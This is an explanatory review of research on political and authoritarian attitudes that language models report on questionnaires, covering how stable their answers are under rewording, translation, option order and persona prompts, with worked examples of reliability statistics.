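# Self-reported political attitudes in language models: how stable they are, whether models can predict them, and what training does to them

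## What it means for a language model to report a political attitude

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given these models political questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people, including scales that measure authoritarianism, and have treated the answers as signs of the models' political attitudes. A self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own beliefs, values or traits.

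Self-reports are much easier to collect than to interpret. The difficulty starts with what psychologists mean by an attitude.

### Attitudes, and why surveys ask so many questions

In political psychology, an attitude is a fairly lasting tendency to view something, such as a policy, group or institution, favourably or unfavourably. Psychologists can't observe this tendency directly, so they infer it from what people say and do. They call an attribute inferred this way a construct. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of research on psychological testing of models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe such tests as samples of behaviour, with the errors that any sampling brings.

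A single answer is weak evidence of an attitude, because someone may agree that courts are too soft only because of a burglary last week or because they misread the question. Such influences differ from one question to the next, so they partly cancel when a researcher adds up twenty answers, while a real attitude shifts all twenty in the same direction. A habit of agreeing with everything does not cancel in this way, so careful test authors word about half their statements so that agreeing indicates the opposite attitude.

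In *A Shorter Version of the RWA Scale*, an essay on his website The Authoritarians, the University of Manitoba psychologist Bob Altemeyer shortened his 20-statement authoritarianism scale using the answers of 4,000 adults in four English-speaking countries. He dropped the weakest statements two at a time until two remained. Those two correlated with each other at .423, compared with an average of .298 among the original twenty, but their sum was much less reliable than the full scale. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to a set of statements are consistent with one another, fell from .896 to .594. The correlation with a separate measure of prejudice fell from .705 to .576. Alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) for k statements with an average correlation of r, so it depends on the number of statements as well as how well they agree.

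These are facts about people, though. The twenty statements form a scale because respondents who accept one tend to accept the others, and even among people the strength of that tendency varies. The scale's alpha was .903 in Canada but only .747 in France, mainly, Altemeyer thinks, because French respondents were readier to agree with whatever they read. A more basic doubt about models is whether their answers mean what the same answers mean when a person gives them, which Ye and colleagues call the problem of construct equivalence. A model could give identical answers every time, which would make the test reliable, but the test could still be invalid.

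### The authoritarianism scales

Theodor Adorno, Else Frenkel-Brunswik, Daniel Levinson and Nevitt Sanford published the first of the scales, the F-scale (F for fascism), in *The Authoritarian Personality* in 1950. According to *The Aggression-Submission-Conventionalism Scale* (Dunwoody and Funke, 2016), they wanted to measure prejudice without naming any minority group, to estimate how receptive a person was to fascism, and to predict antidemocratic tendencies. A typical statement is that obedience and respect for authority are the most important things a child can learn. Psychologists lost faith in the Freudian theory behind the scale. They also could not distinguish authoritarians from people who agree with every statement, because agreement always counted as the authoritarian answer. Researchers still use the scale, and in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and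 colleagues (2025) gave a 30-statement version to eight language models.

Altemeyer revived the subject in 1981 with the concept of right-wing authoritarianism, or RWA. He looked for statements whose answers were correlated and concluded that they measured three things. Authoritarian aggression is a readiness to harm people when one believes that proper authority approves or that the harm will help preserve that authority. Authoritarian submission is a general acceptance of what authorities say and do, and a willingness to comply without further inducement. Conventionalism is a strong commitment to the traditional norms of one's society. One of his statements, paraphrased, is that the country badly needs a mighty leader to destroy the radical new ways that are ruining it.

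That sentence covers all three components, and Altemeyer deliberately wrote many of his statements that way. As a result, a single RWA score can hide differences between the components. Dunwoody and Funke cite a comparison in which Serbs scored higher than New Zealanders on aggression and conventionalism but lower on submission, about a year after Serbs had overthrown the Milošević government. Later scales measure the components separately. This matters for models too, because a developer might well train a model hard against endorsing violence but hardly at all against deferring to officials.

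For decades many psychologists doubted that the left had any equivalent. Altemeyer compared left-wing authoritarianism, or LWA, to the Loch Ness Monster after hardly anyone scored above the midpoint of a scale he had built for it. Costello, Bowes and colleagues (2020), in *Clarifying the Structure and Nature of Left-Wing Authoritarianism*, reply that a midpoint means little without population norms, and that Altemeyer had only looked for direct parallels to the three RWA components. They started again from 108 candidate statements, revised them across six samples totalling 7,258 people, and ended with 39 statements in three groups:

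- revolutionary aggression, the view that those in power deserve punishment and that violence may be justified in overthrowing the established order
- anti-conventionalism, which joins a rejection of traditional values to a belief that conservatives are immoral
- top-down censorship, the wish to have governments and institutions suppress offensive or intolerant speech

LWA is a counterpart to RWA, though not an exact one, and covers coercive and intolerant attitudes held in the name of left-wing goals. The journal version of the same paper, *Clarifying the structure and nature of left-wing authoritarianism* (2021), describes left-wing authoritarians as less dogmatic than right-wing ones and more in favour of centralised state control. Researchers have disputed whether LWA exists, but evidence for it has grown since Altemeyer's joke. *Is the myth of left-wing authoritarianism itself a myth?*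 reports 12 studies, with over 8,000 participants in the United States, in which an LWA scale predicted dogmatism and sensitivity to threat even after controls for ideology. A low RWA score therefore doesn't rule out a high LWA score. For example, a model could reject every call for a mighty leader and still favour shutting down websites that carry hateful opinions.

### Why RWA is not the same as conservatism

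In "right-wing authoritarianism" (RWA), Altemeyer uses "right-wing" in a psychological sense, for people who support whatever authorities are established in their society, so a loyal Stalinist in the Soviet Union would qualify. Stenner (2005), in *Authoritarianism and Conservatism*, separates three predispositions that tend to be lumped together in American politics: authoritarianism, or intolerance of difference; status quo conservatism, a dislike of change; and laissez-faire conservatism, a dislike of government intervention in the economy. A person can want low taxes and slow reform without wanting dissenters punished. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, a benchmark that tests language models for authoritarian tendencies, also stress that RWA does not measure party conservatism.

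The scales are messier than the theory. Costello and colleagues call the prevailing RWA account of authoritarianism largely interchangeable with social conservatism, and Altemeyer's ten-statement version on The Authoritarians gives them some support. Six of the ten statements mention religion, abortion, homosexuality or sexual preferences, including all five on which agreement counts as the non-authoritarian answer. A respondent's views on sex and religion alone could therefore determine at least half the score. This seems a serious worry for models, because training a model to speak respectfully of gay people and atheists will lower its RWA score whether or not its deference to authority changes.

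Some researchers have tried to remove the political content from measures of right-wing authoritarianism (RWA). Dunwoody and Funke wrote new statements without religious content and tested them on 649 people. Aggression, submission and conventionalism each helped predict ethnocentrism, political intolerance and antidemocratic attitudes, and aggression was the most consistent predictor. One RWA statement is about cracking down on deviant groups to save moral standards and preserve law and order. *The role of the behavioural immune system on covid-19 lockdown attitudes* rewords it as a call to eliminate the "negative elements" causing trouble, which a conservative and a revolutionary could both agree with.

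### How developers make a model, and who is answering

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer adjusts the model on a very large amount of text from books, articles and websites until it can predict each fragment well from the ones before it. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained as an assistant.

A base model has no single speaker whose attitude a questionnaire could measure. Its training text came from millions of people who disagreed with each other, and predicting that text well means continuing each passage as its likely author would. Give it the opening of a police union newsletter and it will probably continue in favour of tougher policing; give it the opening of a civil liberties pamphlet and it will probably argue the reverse. As a simplification, one can write the chance of an answer as a sum over possible authors:

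P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | author) × P(author | prompt)

Suppose a survey question with no other context makes it 40% likely that the writer is someone who would agree and 60% likely that the writer is someone who would not. If the model answers a hundred times, it will agree about forty times. That rate reflects a mixture of writers, who may all hold strong views, and a small change to the prompt changes the mixture.

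Everything that follows the base model is post-training, and it usually comes in stages.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-word training on a much smaller set of example conversations, in which an assistant replies the way the developer wants. This teaches the model to answer questions as a consistent, polite speaker that refers to itself as "I".

Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a second model. Either method can change the political opinions a model expresses, even if nobody has written a rule about politics.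 If the judges consistently prefer hedged replies to blunt ones, or tolerant replies to harsh ones, the model will become more likely to give hedged or tolerant replies.

Later reinforcement learning often rewards results that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a math problem or code that passes its tests. These rewards do not concern politics, but they could still shift a model's political answers as a side effect.

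Outsiders can rarely compare these stages, since most companies release only the finished model. Olmo 3 is an exception, so Einwiller and colleagues could run their tests on a base version, a version after supervised fine-tuning, one after DPO and one after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

Post-training gives a language model a default speaker, so it makes more sense to ask what "the model" thinks, but it doesn't settle what the answer represents. An instruction to play a role can still replace the default speaker with another. The model may also have seen the questionnaire during training. Altemeyer's scale is free on the web with its scoring key, and a model trained on it could reproduce the socially acceptable answer from memory. Ye and colleagues define a construct in a model as a systematic pattern in its responses and make no claim about an underlying psychological state.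 Under this definition, a model has an authoritarian attitude if its answers lean authoritarian with some regularity, and researchers can measure how regular that pattern is.

### Agreement, self-identification, self-prediction and behaviour

Writers use the term "political attitude" for four different measurements of a model, and they often conflate them. One of the survey questions in AuAu can illustrate the differences. Paraphrased, it is the statement that the country needs a decent dose of law and order instead of more civil rights.

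- Agreement: the researcher shows the model the statement and records how far it agrees, either on a fixed scale or in free text that a judge then rates.
- Self-identification: the researcher asks the model for a label or a position, for instance whether it is a law-and-order conservative, a liberal or neither.
- Self-prediction: the researcher asks how the model would answer the statement under some other condition, say in German, or straight after a news story about a riot.
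- Political behaviour in a task: a user asks for a policing plan for a city, and the researcher looks at what the plan contains.

A hypothetical model might disagree with the statement, decline every political label, and predict that reading a story about a riot would not change its answer, but then agree after reading the story. When a user asks for help after a week of looting, the same model might draft a plan with a curfew, wider search powers and a ban on demonstrations, without mentioning residents' rights. None of this would be surprising. Agreement can depend on wording, here perhaps on the phrase "instead of". The model may decline labels out of a habit from post-training. To predict its answer correctly, it needs some information about how it responds in a situation it is not in. The plan may reflect what policing plans usually look like, or what the user seems to want, more than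 anything the model would put on a questionnaire.

Dunwoody and Funke object that the statement is not clearly about aggression. They also argue that a measure of authoritarianism should predict support for cutting civil liberties, so a scale that includes such support is partly predicting itself. It would therefore be unsurprising if people who agree with the statement also back tough policing. For the same reason, a mismatch between the two measures in a model would be hard to explain by a difference in their subjects.

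Studies have found that the political attitudes a model expresses can differ between tasks. Einwiller and colleagues tested 17 models and found substantial agreement with authoritarian positions on questionnaires but much less authoritarian content in ordinary political writing tasks, though they note that such tasks may offer fewer opportunities to express it. They also wrote 120 short scenarios in which a model picks one of five courses of action. Authoritarian aggression was high in these scenarios but very low in free-text answers to the questionnaires. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that most of their eight models scored on the non-authoritarian side of the F-scale, yet the models often named authoritarian figures when asked for a role model of a given nationality. The role-model result is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model may name a dictator because he is the most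 famous person from a country. Einwiller and colleagues make a similar criticism.

People's actions do not always match their stated attitudes either. *Dangerous Worldview and Perceived Sociopolitical Control* notes that theories of the authoritarian personality have struggled to predict authoritarian behaviour, and that circumstances can also prompt it. So a gap between a model's answers and its actions does not by itself show that the model is concealing something or that its answers are meaningless.

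The value of a self-report depends on three questions. Do a model's answers stay the same when someone rewords the question, translates it, or puts other text in front of it? Can the model predict what it will answer and how that answer will change? When training changes the answers, does it also change the disposition that shapes the model's other work, or only the report? One of several rival explanations for a change in answers is suppression, the hypothesis that training stops a model from stating a disposition that still shapes its behaviour. If a model agrees with the law-and-order statement before preference training and disagrees afterwards, its policing plan may or may not have changed too, and someone has to ask for the plan to find out.

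## Whether the answers hold when the question changes

The Political Compass Test (PCT) is a free online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns their choices into an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and +10. Researchers have given the test to language models since at least January 2023, and most have found that the models score in the libertarian left.

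Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, argued that these placements depend heavily on how researchers ask. They found 12 earlier studies that had given a model the test. Ten had pressed the model to pick one of the four options, and only three had checked robustness beyond repeating the same prompt. When Röttger and colleagues ran such checks on up to ten models, the answers often changed.

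In the same year, Ceron, Falk and colleagues built a stricter test in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. It used 239 policy statements from seven European countries' voting advice websites, which tell voters which party they agree with. The researchers put each statement to six models in many versions, drew 30 answers to each prompt, and counted a model's position only if it held across every variation. They also distinguished a political bias, a preference on a particular policy, from a political worldview, which requires preferences that fit together across policies.

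Between them, these papers and their successors test five kinds of stability:

- over repeated runs: the model gives the same answer when the researcher sends the same prompt again
- under rewording: the answer survives a paraphrase, and reverses when the statement is negated
- under a changed format: the answer does not depend on the order of the options or on whether the model has to pick one
- across languages: a translated question gets the same answer
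- across issues: answers on different subjects add up to one political outlook

### Running the same prompt again

A model's answer usually depends partly on chance. The model gives each possible next fragment of text a probability, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. When a setting called temperature is at zero, the program takes the most probable fragment, and higher values make the others more likely to be drawn.

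Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put survey questions, bills and court cases to 43 models at a temperature of zero. The answers hardly varied between runs, with a median Fleiss' kappa above 0.95 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is reassuring but not very informative, because a temperature of zero is meant to remove randomness.

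Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, varied the sampling settings instead. They gave four small open models the PCT under ten prompts, with two values each for temperature and two other settings. The only significant change in scores was in Falcon, when they varied the number of candidate continuations the program keeps as it generates text. No setting significantly changed scores on 8 Values, a similar test with four axes. So sampling settings don't seem to push a model's average score in any direction. The analysis could have missed small effects, though, because it compared settings without controlling for the much larger differences between prompts.

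There is also a catch in treating a low temperature as stability, which Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, bring out. They gave the PCT to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 sampled set-ups, which varied the language, the instructions, the answer labels and the order of the options. They did not draw answers at all. They read off the probability that the model assigned to each of the four options and computed the expected score. This lets them split the total variance of a score C into two parts, where s is one way of asking:

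Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

E[Var(C | s)] is the variation between reruns of the same prompt, and Var(E[C | s]) is the variation between prompts. In the four largest models, the total variance stayed roughly the same as the temperature changed. Lowering the temperature mostly reduced the variation between reruns and increased the variation between prompts.

For example, suppose a model agrees with a statement 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another. At a temperature of 1, the answer often changes between reruns, but the two wordings give nearly the same average. At a temperature of 0, every rerun gives the same answer, but changing the wording flips it from agree to disagree. A researcher who only repeated the same prompt at 0 would conclude that the model had a firm view, when it was close to undecided.

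### Rewording the question

Röttger and his co-authors tested rewording on the two models that had given the most usable answers, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They kept the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test the same and changed only the request before them, for example by replacing "opinion" with "view" in "What is your opinion on the following proposition". Mistral scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social axis when they asked for its "perspective", and −6.0 and −3.5 when they asked how it "perceives" the statement. GPT-3.5 moved from −1.5 and −1.9 to −3.2 and −4.4 between two other phrasings. These gaps are larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's chart for the 2020 election.

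Mistral and GPT-3.5 both stayed in the libertarian left throughout, but their answers to individual statements were much less stable. Across the ten phrasings, Mistral contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". A simple correction for wording wouldn't help, because Mistral scored further left when the prompt used "perceives", while GPT-3.5 scored less far left.

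Kamal and colleagues reused the same ten prompts on their four models and confirmed that the choice of prompt strongly affects economic scores. The effect on social scores, which matter more for authoritarianism, was less uniform. On 8 Values, the prompt significantly affected every axis in every model.

Both studies used small or old models, and there is some evidence that larger ones answer more consistently. Ceron and colleagues paraphrased each statement three ways, negated it, and wrote an opposite without using "not". A model with a real position would have to switch between agreeing and disagreeing when given the negation or the opposite. Reliability rose with the number of parameters, from models with 7 billion to one with 70 billion.

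Aldahoul and colleagues ran the broadest check on recent models. Their main prompt told each model to pretend to be a US voter. They compared the answers with those from versions that changed the verb, dropped the role, or asked the model to answer as a language model. Among the 33 models that took a position often enough to compare, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa for new verbs, about the same without the role, and above 0.6 for the "as a language model" version. That last version led several models outside this group to refuse.

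The paper calls the positions "essentially invariant" to the choice of verb, which seems generous. If support and opposition were equally common, a kappa of 0.7 would mean that about 15% of the answers had changed. A model's overall leaning can easily stay the same despite that many changes, but quoting a single answer as the model's opinion is riskier.

### Changing the format and the order of the options

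The most basic instability is in whether the model takes a position at all. When Röttger's team showed ten models the four options without insisting on a choice, a version of Mistral 7B picked an option most often, for 75.8% of the statements. Neither version of GPT-4 ever did. In 95 of the 100 unusable replies the team read, the model stressed that it could not hold or express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Only six were refusals to engage.

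Pressing models to choose an option had uneven effects. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the prompt raised compliance in one version of GPT-3.5, while the Llama 2 models, which had followed plainer instructions, stopped answering. GPT-4 gave few or no usable answers at any level of pressure. If a model chooses among the four options only under pressure, its score describes what it does under an instruction that few users would give. Answers also changed when Röttger and colleagues let the models reply freely. Debevc and colleagues found that scores changed systematically when a model wrote a free answer before choosing an option, though the direct comparison rests on only 12 matched prompts per model.

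The order of the options can distort scores in a different way, especially on the social axis of the PCT. Debevc's team worked out the test's hidden scoring by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website. Of the 43 statements that count towards the social score, agreement moves the score in one direction on 31 and in the other on only 12. A program that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", therefore scores +4.36 on the social axis, which looks clearly authoritarian, and about 0 on the economic axis.

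Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop the base version of Mistral Nemo because it answered "support" to every question when "support" came first and "oppose" to every question when "oppose" came first. Most of their finished models answered consistently when the options were shuffled, but Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest, did not. Researchers often ask each question with the options in several orders and average the answers, so that a preference for a position cancels out. A model that always picks the same position then averages zero on both axes, as random guessing does, and looks like a centrist. A model that agrees with every statement, whatever the order of the options, can still score far from the centre.

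Einwiller and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in their 15 questionnaires and compared each model's authoritarian response rate (ARR), the share of its answers that take the authoritarian side, whether strongly or weakly. Across models, the rates in the two orders correlated at 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.97) when models had to pick an option, and at 0.73 (0.52 to 0.88) when they answered in free text. The average rate barely changed in either case.

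A correlation of 0.93 means that the models largely kept their places relative to one another, but a given model may still have changed its answer to a given statement. The lower figure for free text is surprising, since the order of the options should matter less when a model is writing an argument. The scoring may be part of the reason. Three other models judged which side each free-text answer took, and a comparison with human annotation showed that they identified only 38% of the authoritarian answers. Noise of that size would lower the correlation even if the models' positions had not changed.

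### Asking in another language

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the official PCT translations in 14 languages to seven open models, with 11 phrasings of the request in each language. On the social axis, the number of language pairs with significantly different scores ranged from 16 of 91 for Qwen-3-8B to 53 of 91 for Aya-Expanse-32B. The smaller Aya model's answers were in the authoritarian right in Turkish but around the centre in most other languages.

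The larger models often had more pairs of languages with statistically significant differences, even though their answers in different languages were closer together on the chart. A statistical test can detect smaller gaps between languages when a model answers consistently within each one, so the number of significant pairs is a poor guide to the size of the differences.

Debevc's team also tested 14 languages and found that language typically moved a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. They saw no simple divide between widely used languages and others, as Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved scores about as much as French or German. They interpreted the shifts as measurement drift, whereas Gurgurov's team saw real ideological variation between languages.

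The most careful attempt to explain such shifts is *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026). They gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the test, sending each statement separately and repeating the whole test four times at a temperature of 0.5. The economic score was left of centre in all 15 combinations of model and language, and the social score was libertarian in 14.

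Scores moved a lot within that region. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, went from −5.7 and −3.9 in English to −0.9 and +0.3 in French. GPT-4o moved the other way, from −5.3 to −7.7 on the social axis. GPT-5.2, the newest, became 1.7 points more left-wing in French. Qwen-2.5 hardly moved. Every shift that was robust to the choice of statements was more than twice its standard deviation across the four runs, so these shifts are not sampling noise. Switching from English reversed four or five of the ten pairwise rankings between models, depending on the language and axis, though some of those models were nearly tied in English.

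A model's Spanish score could differ from its English one because the model responds differently in Spanish or because the Spanish questionnaire differs slightly in meaning. The researchers therefore retranslated the questionnaire into Spanish and French with the translation program DeepL. The new Spanish text differed from the official one in 55 of 62 statements, yet the pattern of shifts was almost the same, and 12 of the 13 robust shifts remained. The wording of the official translations is therefore unlikely to explain the shifts.

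The results held up less well when the questions were reworded. The team paraphrased all three versions by translating them into German and back. GPT-3.5's Spanish answers had been 2.1 points more right-wing than its English ones, but this difference disappeared after paraphrasing. In English, four of the five models moved between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right economically. On a different political test, answers still differed between languages, but often in other directions.

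Levy Yeyati and colleagues do not claim a pure effect of language, because their main design changes the language and the questionnaire version together, and they collected the answers to the new translations in separate sessions. They show that a score is specific to the language and text used, but they can't separate the effects of the two. They also cite a contrary result from Weeber and colleagues, who found very few differences across five Western European languages when they used statements from voting advice websites. Those statements are more concrete than many in the Political Compass Test.

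### Whether the answers form a scale

A total score only means something if the statements belong together, which researchers usually check with Cronbach's alpha. For k statements,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σsᵢ² / sₜ²)

where sᵢ² is the variance across respondents of the answers to statement i, and sₜ² is the variance of their total scores. When the answers are consistent with one another, the totals spread out, the fraction shrinks and alpha approaches 1. If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the totals simply equals the sum of the separate variances and alpha is 0.

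Suppose four models answer three authoritarian statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Respondent | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Model C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Model D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The separate variances add up to 5.5, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 5.5 / 14.5), or about 0.93, which is excellent.

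Now suppose the respondents are four runs of Model A, with the answers (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1). Each statement has a variance of 0.25 and the totals have a variance of 0.75, so alpha is 0, even though the model rejected every statement on every run. Alpha is low because the answers differ only by random variation between runs, and the variation on one statement is unrelated to the variation on another. If the model had given exactly the same answers each time, all the variances would be zero and alpha would be undefined.

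So the same questionnaire can look highly reliable or completely unreliable depending on who counts as a respondent. AuAu, the benchmark by Einwiller's team, has ten runs of each of 17 models. Alpha over the 17 models would show whether models that accept one authoritarian statement tend to accept the others, which is closest to what alpha measures in people. But 17 is a very small sample, and four of them are training stages of one model, Olmo 3. Alpha over all 170 sets of answers would treat ten runs of one model as ten separate people. Neither version would show whether any single model is coherent.

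The results in AuAu were mixed. Einwiller and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for both alpha and McDonald's omega, a related measure that lets some statements reflect the trait more strongly than others. They name two scales that passed: Rokeach's dogmatism scale, which aims to capture intolerance on the left as well as the right, and Oesterreich's scale of authoritarian personality characteristics. They also name two that fell well short, both derived from Altemeyer's right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) scale: the 12-statement RWA3D, which measures aggression, submission and conventionalism separately, and the six-statement Very Short Authoritarianism scale.

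They suggest that the scales with several components transfer less well to models. Length may explain the difference equally well, since the two successful scales have 40 and 46 statements. If the average correlation between statements were 0.1 in every scale, alpha would rise with length alone, from about 0.40 for six statements to 0.57 for 12 and 0.82 for 40. The dogmatism scale also has no reversed statements, so a habit of agreeing would raise its alpha. Oesterreich's scale does have them, so its success is more convincing. RWA3D's weak result also matters for the 120 behavioural scenarios, because the team built them on the same 12 statements.

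The researchers also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether answers correlate in the pattern the theory predicts. Answers to statements about aggression, for instance, should correlate more with each other than with answers to statements about submission. The models' answers did not fit the human pattern by the usual standards. Free-text answers fitted somewhat better, and were close to an acceptable fit on a nine-statement short scale and on Altemeyer's measure of belief in a dangerous world. If the three components don't separate in models as they do in people, a model's "submission" score may not measure submission.

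### Opposed positions behind a moderate average

A score near the middle can come from mild answers or from strong answers that cancel out. In Debevc's study, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had an average position close to zero on both axes, but it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for nearly 80% of the statements. Its answers were left as often as right and libertarian as often as authoritarian, as random answering would produce. The largest Gemma model leaned left and libertarian, with 71% of its economic answers on the left and 70% of its social answers on the libertarian side, but about three in ten of its social answers were still authoritarian.

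Aldahoul and colleagues argue that models look moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on different political issues offset each other. They asked the models 46 questions from a large US election survey, covering areas such as abortion, guns and policing. Mistral Large took liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on the police. Of eight models they compared in detail, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini on climate.

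The examples are striking, but the survey data fit the argument less well than the abstract suggests. Every model came out on the Democratic side overall. About half of the positions on single issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's, which leaves little on the right to offset the liberal positions. The models did look moderate when they voted on bills and court cases, siding sometimes with each party. But the researchers note that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is the conservative one, so some of that balance may be guesswork.

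The earlier European results point to the same weakness as Mistral Large's. In Ceron and colleagues' tests, the larger models reliably favoured environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society, and had no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy. But they also reliably favoured law and order, which is a right-wing position on those questionnaires. Support for tough policing is close to what psychologists call authoritarian aggression, so a libertarian-left average is weak evidence that a model rejects authoritarian aggression.

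One reply is that people are inconsistent too, and by one measure the typical voter is less consistent than the models. Fewer than 20% of voters hold ideologically consistent views, according to research that Aldahoul's team cites. The team's own data allow a direct comparison between models and 60,000 US voters. They coded each answer +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, then computed the variance of each respondent's 46 answers, which is 0 for a respondent who always takes the same side and 1 for one who splits evenly. The median voter scored 0.79, strong partisans averaged 0.61, and the models averaged 0.60. A score of 0.79 means taking the same side on about 73% of the questions, and 0.60 means about 82%.

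The reply works for inconsistency across issues, at least when models are playing US voters, as these were, but not for the other kinds. A voter may be liberal on health care and conservative on policing for decades, whereas GPT-3.5 changed its answer about sex outside marriage because "thoughts" was replaced with "view". Kamal and colleagues state that people do not change their answers when the framing changes, but they tested no people, and the fact that survey designers reverse statements suggests that people are affected too. A fair comparison would give the same ten paraphrases to people and to models and count the reversals in each.

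On present evidence, the most stable part of a model's political self-report is the broad region it falls in. All but the smallest models tend to stay in the libertarian left when questions are repeated or reworded, and in most languages, provided the researcher averages over the order of the options. Exact scores, rankings of similar models and answers to single statements are not stable enough to rely on. The question format matters most, since some models take no position unless a prompt forces them to. Models are about as consistent across issues as strong partisans, with law and order as a recurring exception. On the authoritarianism scales, comparisons between models hold when the options are reversed, but it is still unclear whether the short RWA scales measure one thing in a model, let alone three.

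## How personas, instructions and reading material move the answers

Besides rewording questions, which doesn't change their political content, researchers have added political material to the prompt: a character for the model to play, an instruction from the company that runs the chatbot, an article to read, or information about what the user believes. All four can change the answers. The shifts tend to be largest when the prompt asks most directly for a political position, but the studies used different models and scales, so any exact ranking is uncertain.

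### Playing a character

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues gave seven open models 200,000 short descriptions of invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach, from the public collection PersonaHub. Each model took the Political Compass Test (PCT) as every character three times: with the description alone, with the label "right-authoritarian" added, and with "left-libertarian" added. This produced more than 260 million answers.

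The table shows how far each label moved the average score from its value with the description alone. Positive numbers are moves to the right or towards authoritarianism.

| Model | "Right-authoritarian", economic | "Right-authoritarian", social | "Left-libertarian", economic | "Left-libertarian", social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
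| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The "right-authoritarian" label moved every model in the intended direction on both axes. It moved the three largest models about seven points on the social axis, over a third of the 20-point scale. By comparison, translating the test typically moved a score by less than one point in the study by Debevc's team. The "left-libertarian" label usually had a smaller effect, probably in part because the models' answers for unlabeled characters were already mostly in the libertarian left.

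Three of the four small models moved right instead of left on the economic axis when they played left-libertarians. Qwen2.5 7B ended up more than a point further right as a "left-libertarian" than as a "right-authoritarian". A plausible explanation is that "libertarian" in American usage usually means someone who wants free markets and low taxes, and a small model may give that word more weight than "left". Consistent with this, all seven models moved towards the libertarian end of the social axis. If this is right, the label caused the error, rather than any resistance to the persona, and replacing it with "anti-authoritarian socialist" should fix it.

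With 200,000 characters, even a tiny shift is statistically significant, so significance tests are of little use here. Raw point shifts are easier to compare than standardised effect sizes, which can mislead because they divide each shift by how much the answers vary between characters. Qwen2.5 7B gave similar answers for most characters, so its shift of 2.83 points has an effect size of 3.94, while Llama 3.1 8B's larger shift of 4.52 points has an effect size of 2.99.

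But the PCT is a crude measure of authoritarianism. *The Ethics Engine* (Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, 2025) describes a program that gives models proper psychological scales under different personas. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh used it to give GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok a 22-statement right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) scale and the 39-statement left-wing authoritarianism (LWA) scale. Some prompts asked for neutral answers, while others assigned an identity, such as "You are an extremely conservative person in the US". The team collected over 10,000 answers and compared them with those of a human sample.

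Under neutral prompts, the models expressed roughly half as much right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) as people typically do. When asked to answer as extreme conservatives, they overstated RWA, with scores that Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos call unrealistic, and understated left-wing authoritarianism (LWA). When asked to answer as extreme liberals, the three models differed considerably in how much LWA they expressed.

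The overshoot suggests that the models were playing a caricature. Real conservatives disagree about obedience and punishment, but the prompt describes a single person whose only known trait is being extremely conservative. The scores also barely varied between runs, with standard errors often below 0.1. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos contrast this with the variation among people, but the comparison isn't fair because running one character many times is more like interviewing the same person repeatedly than surveying a population.

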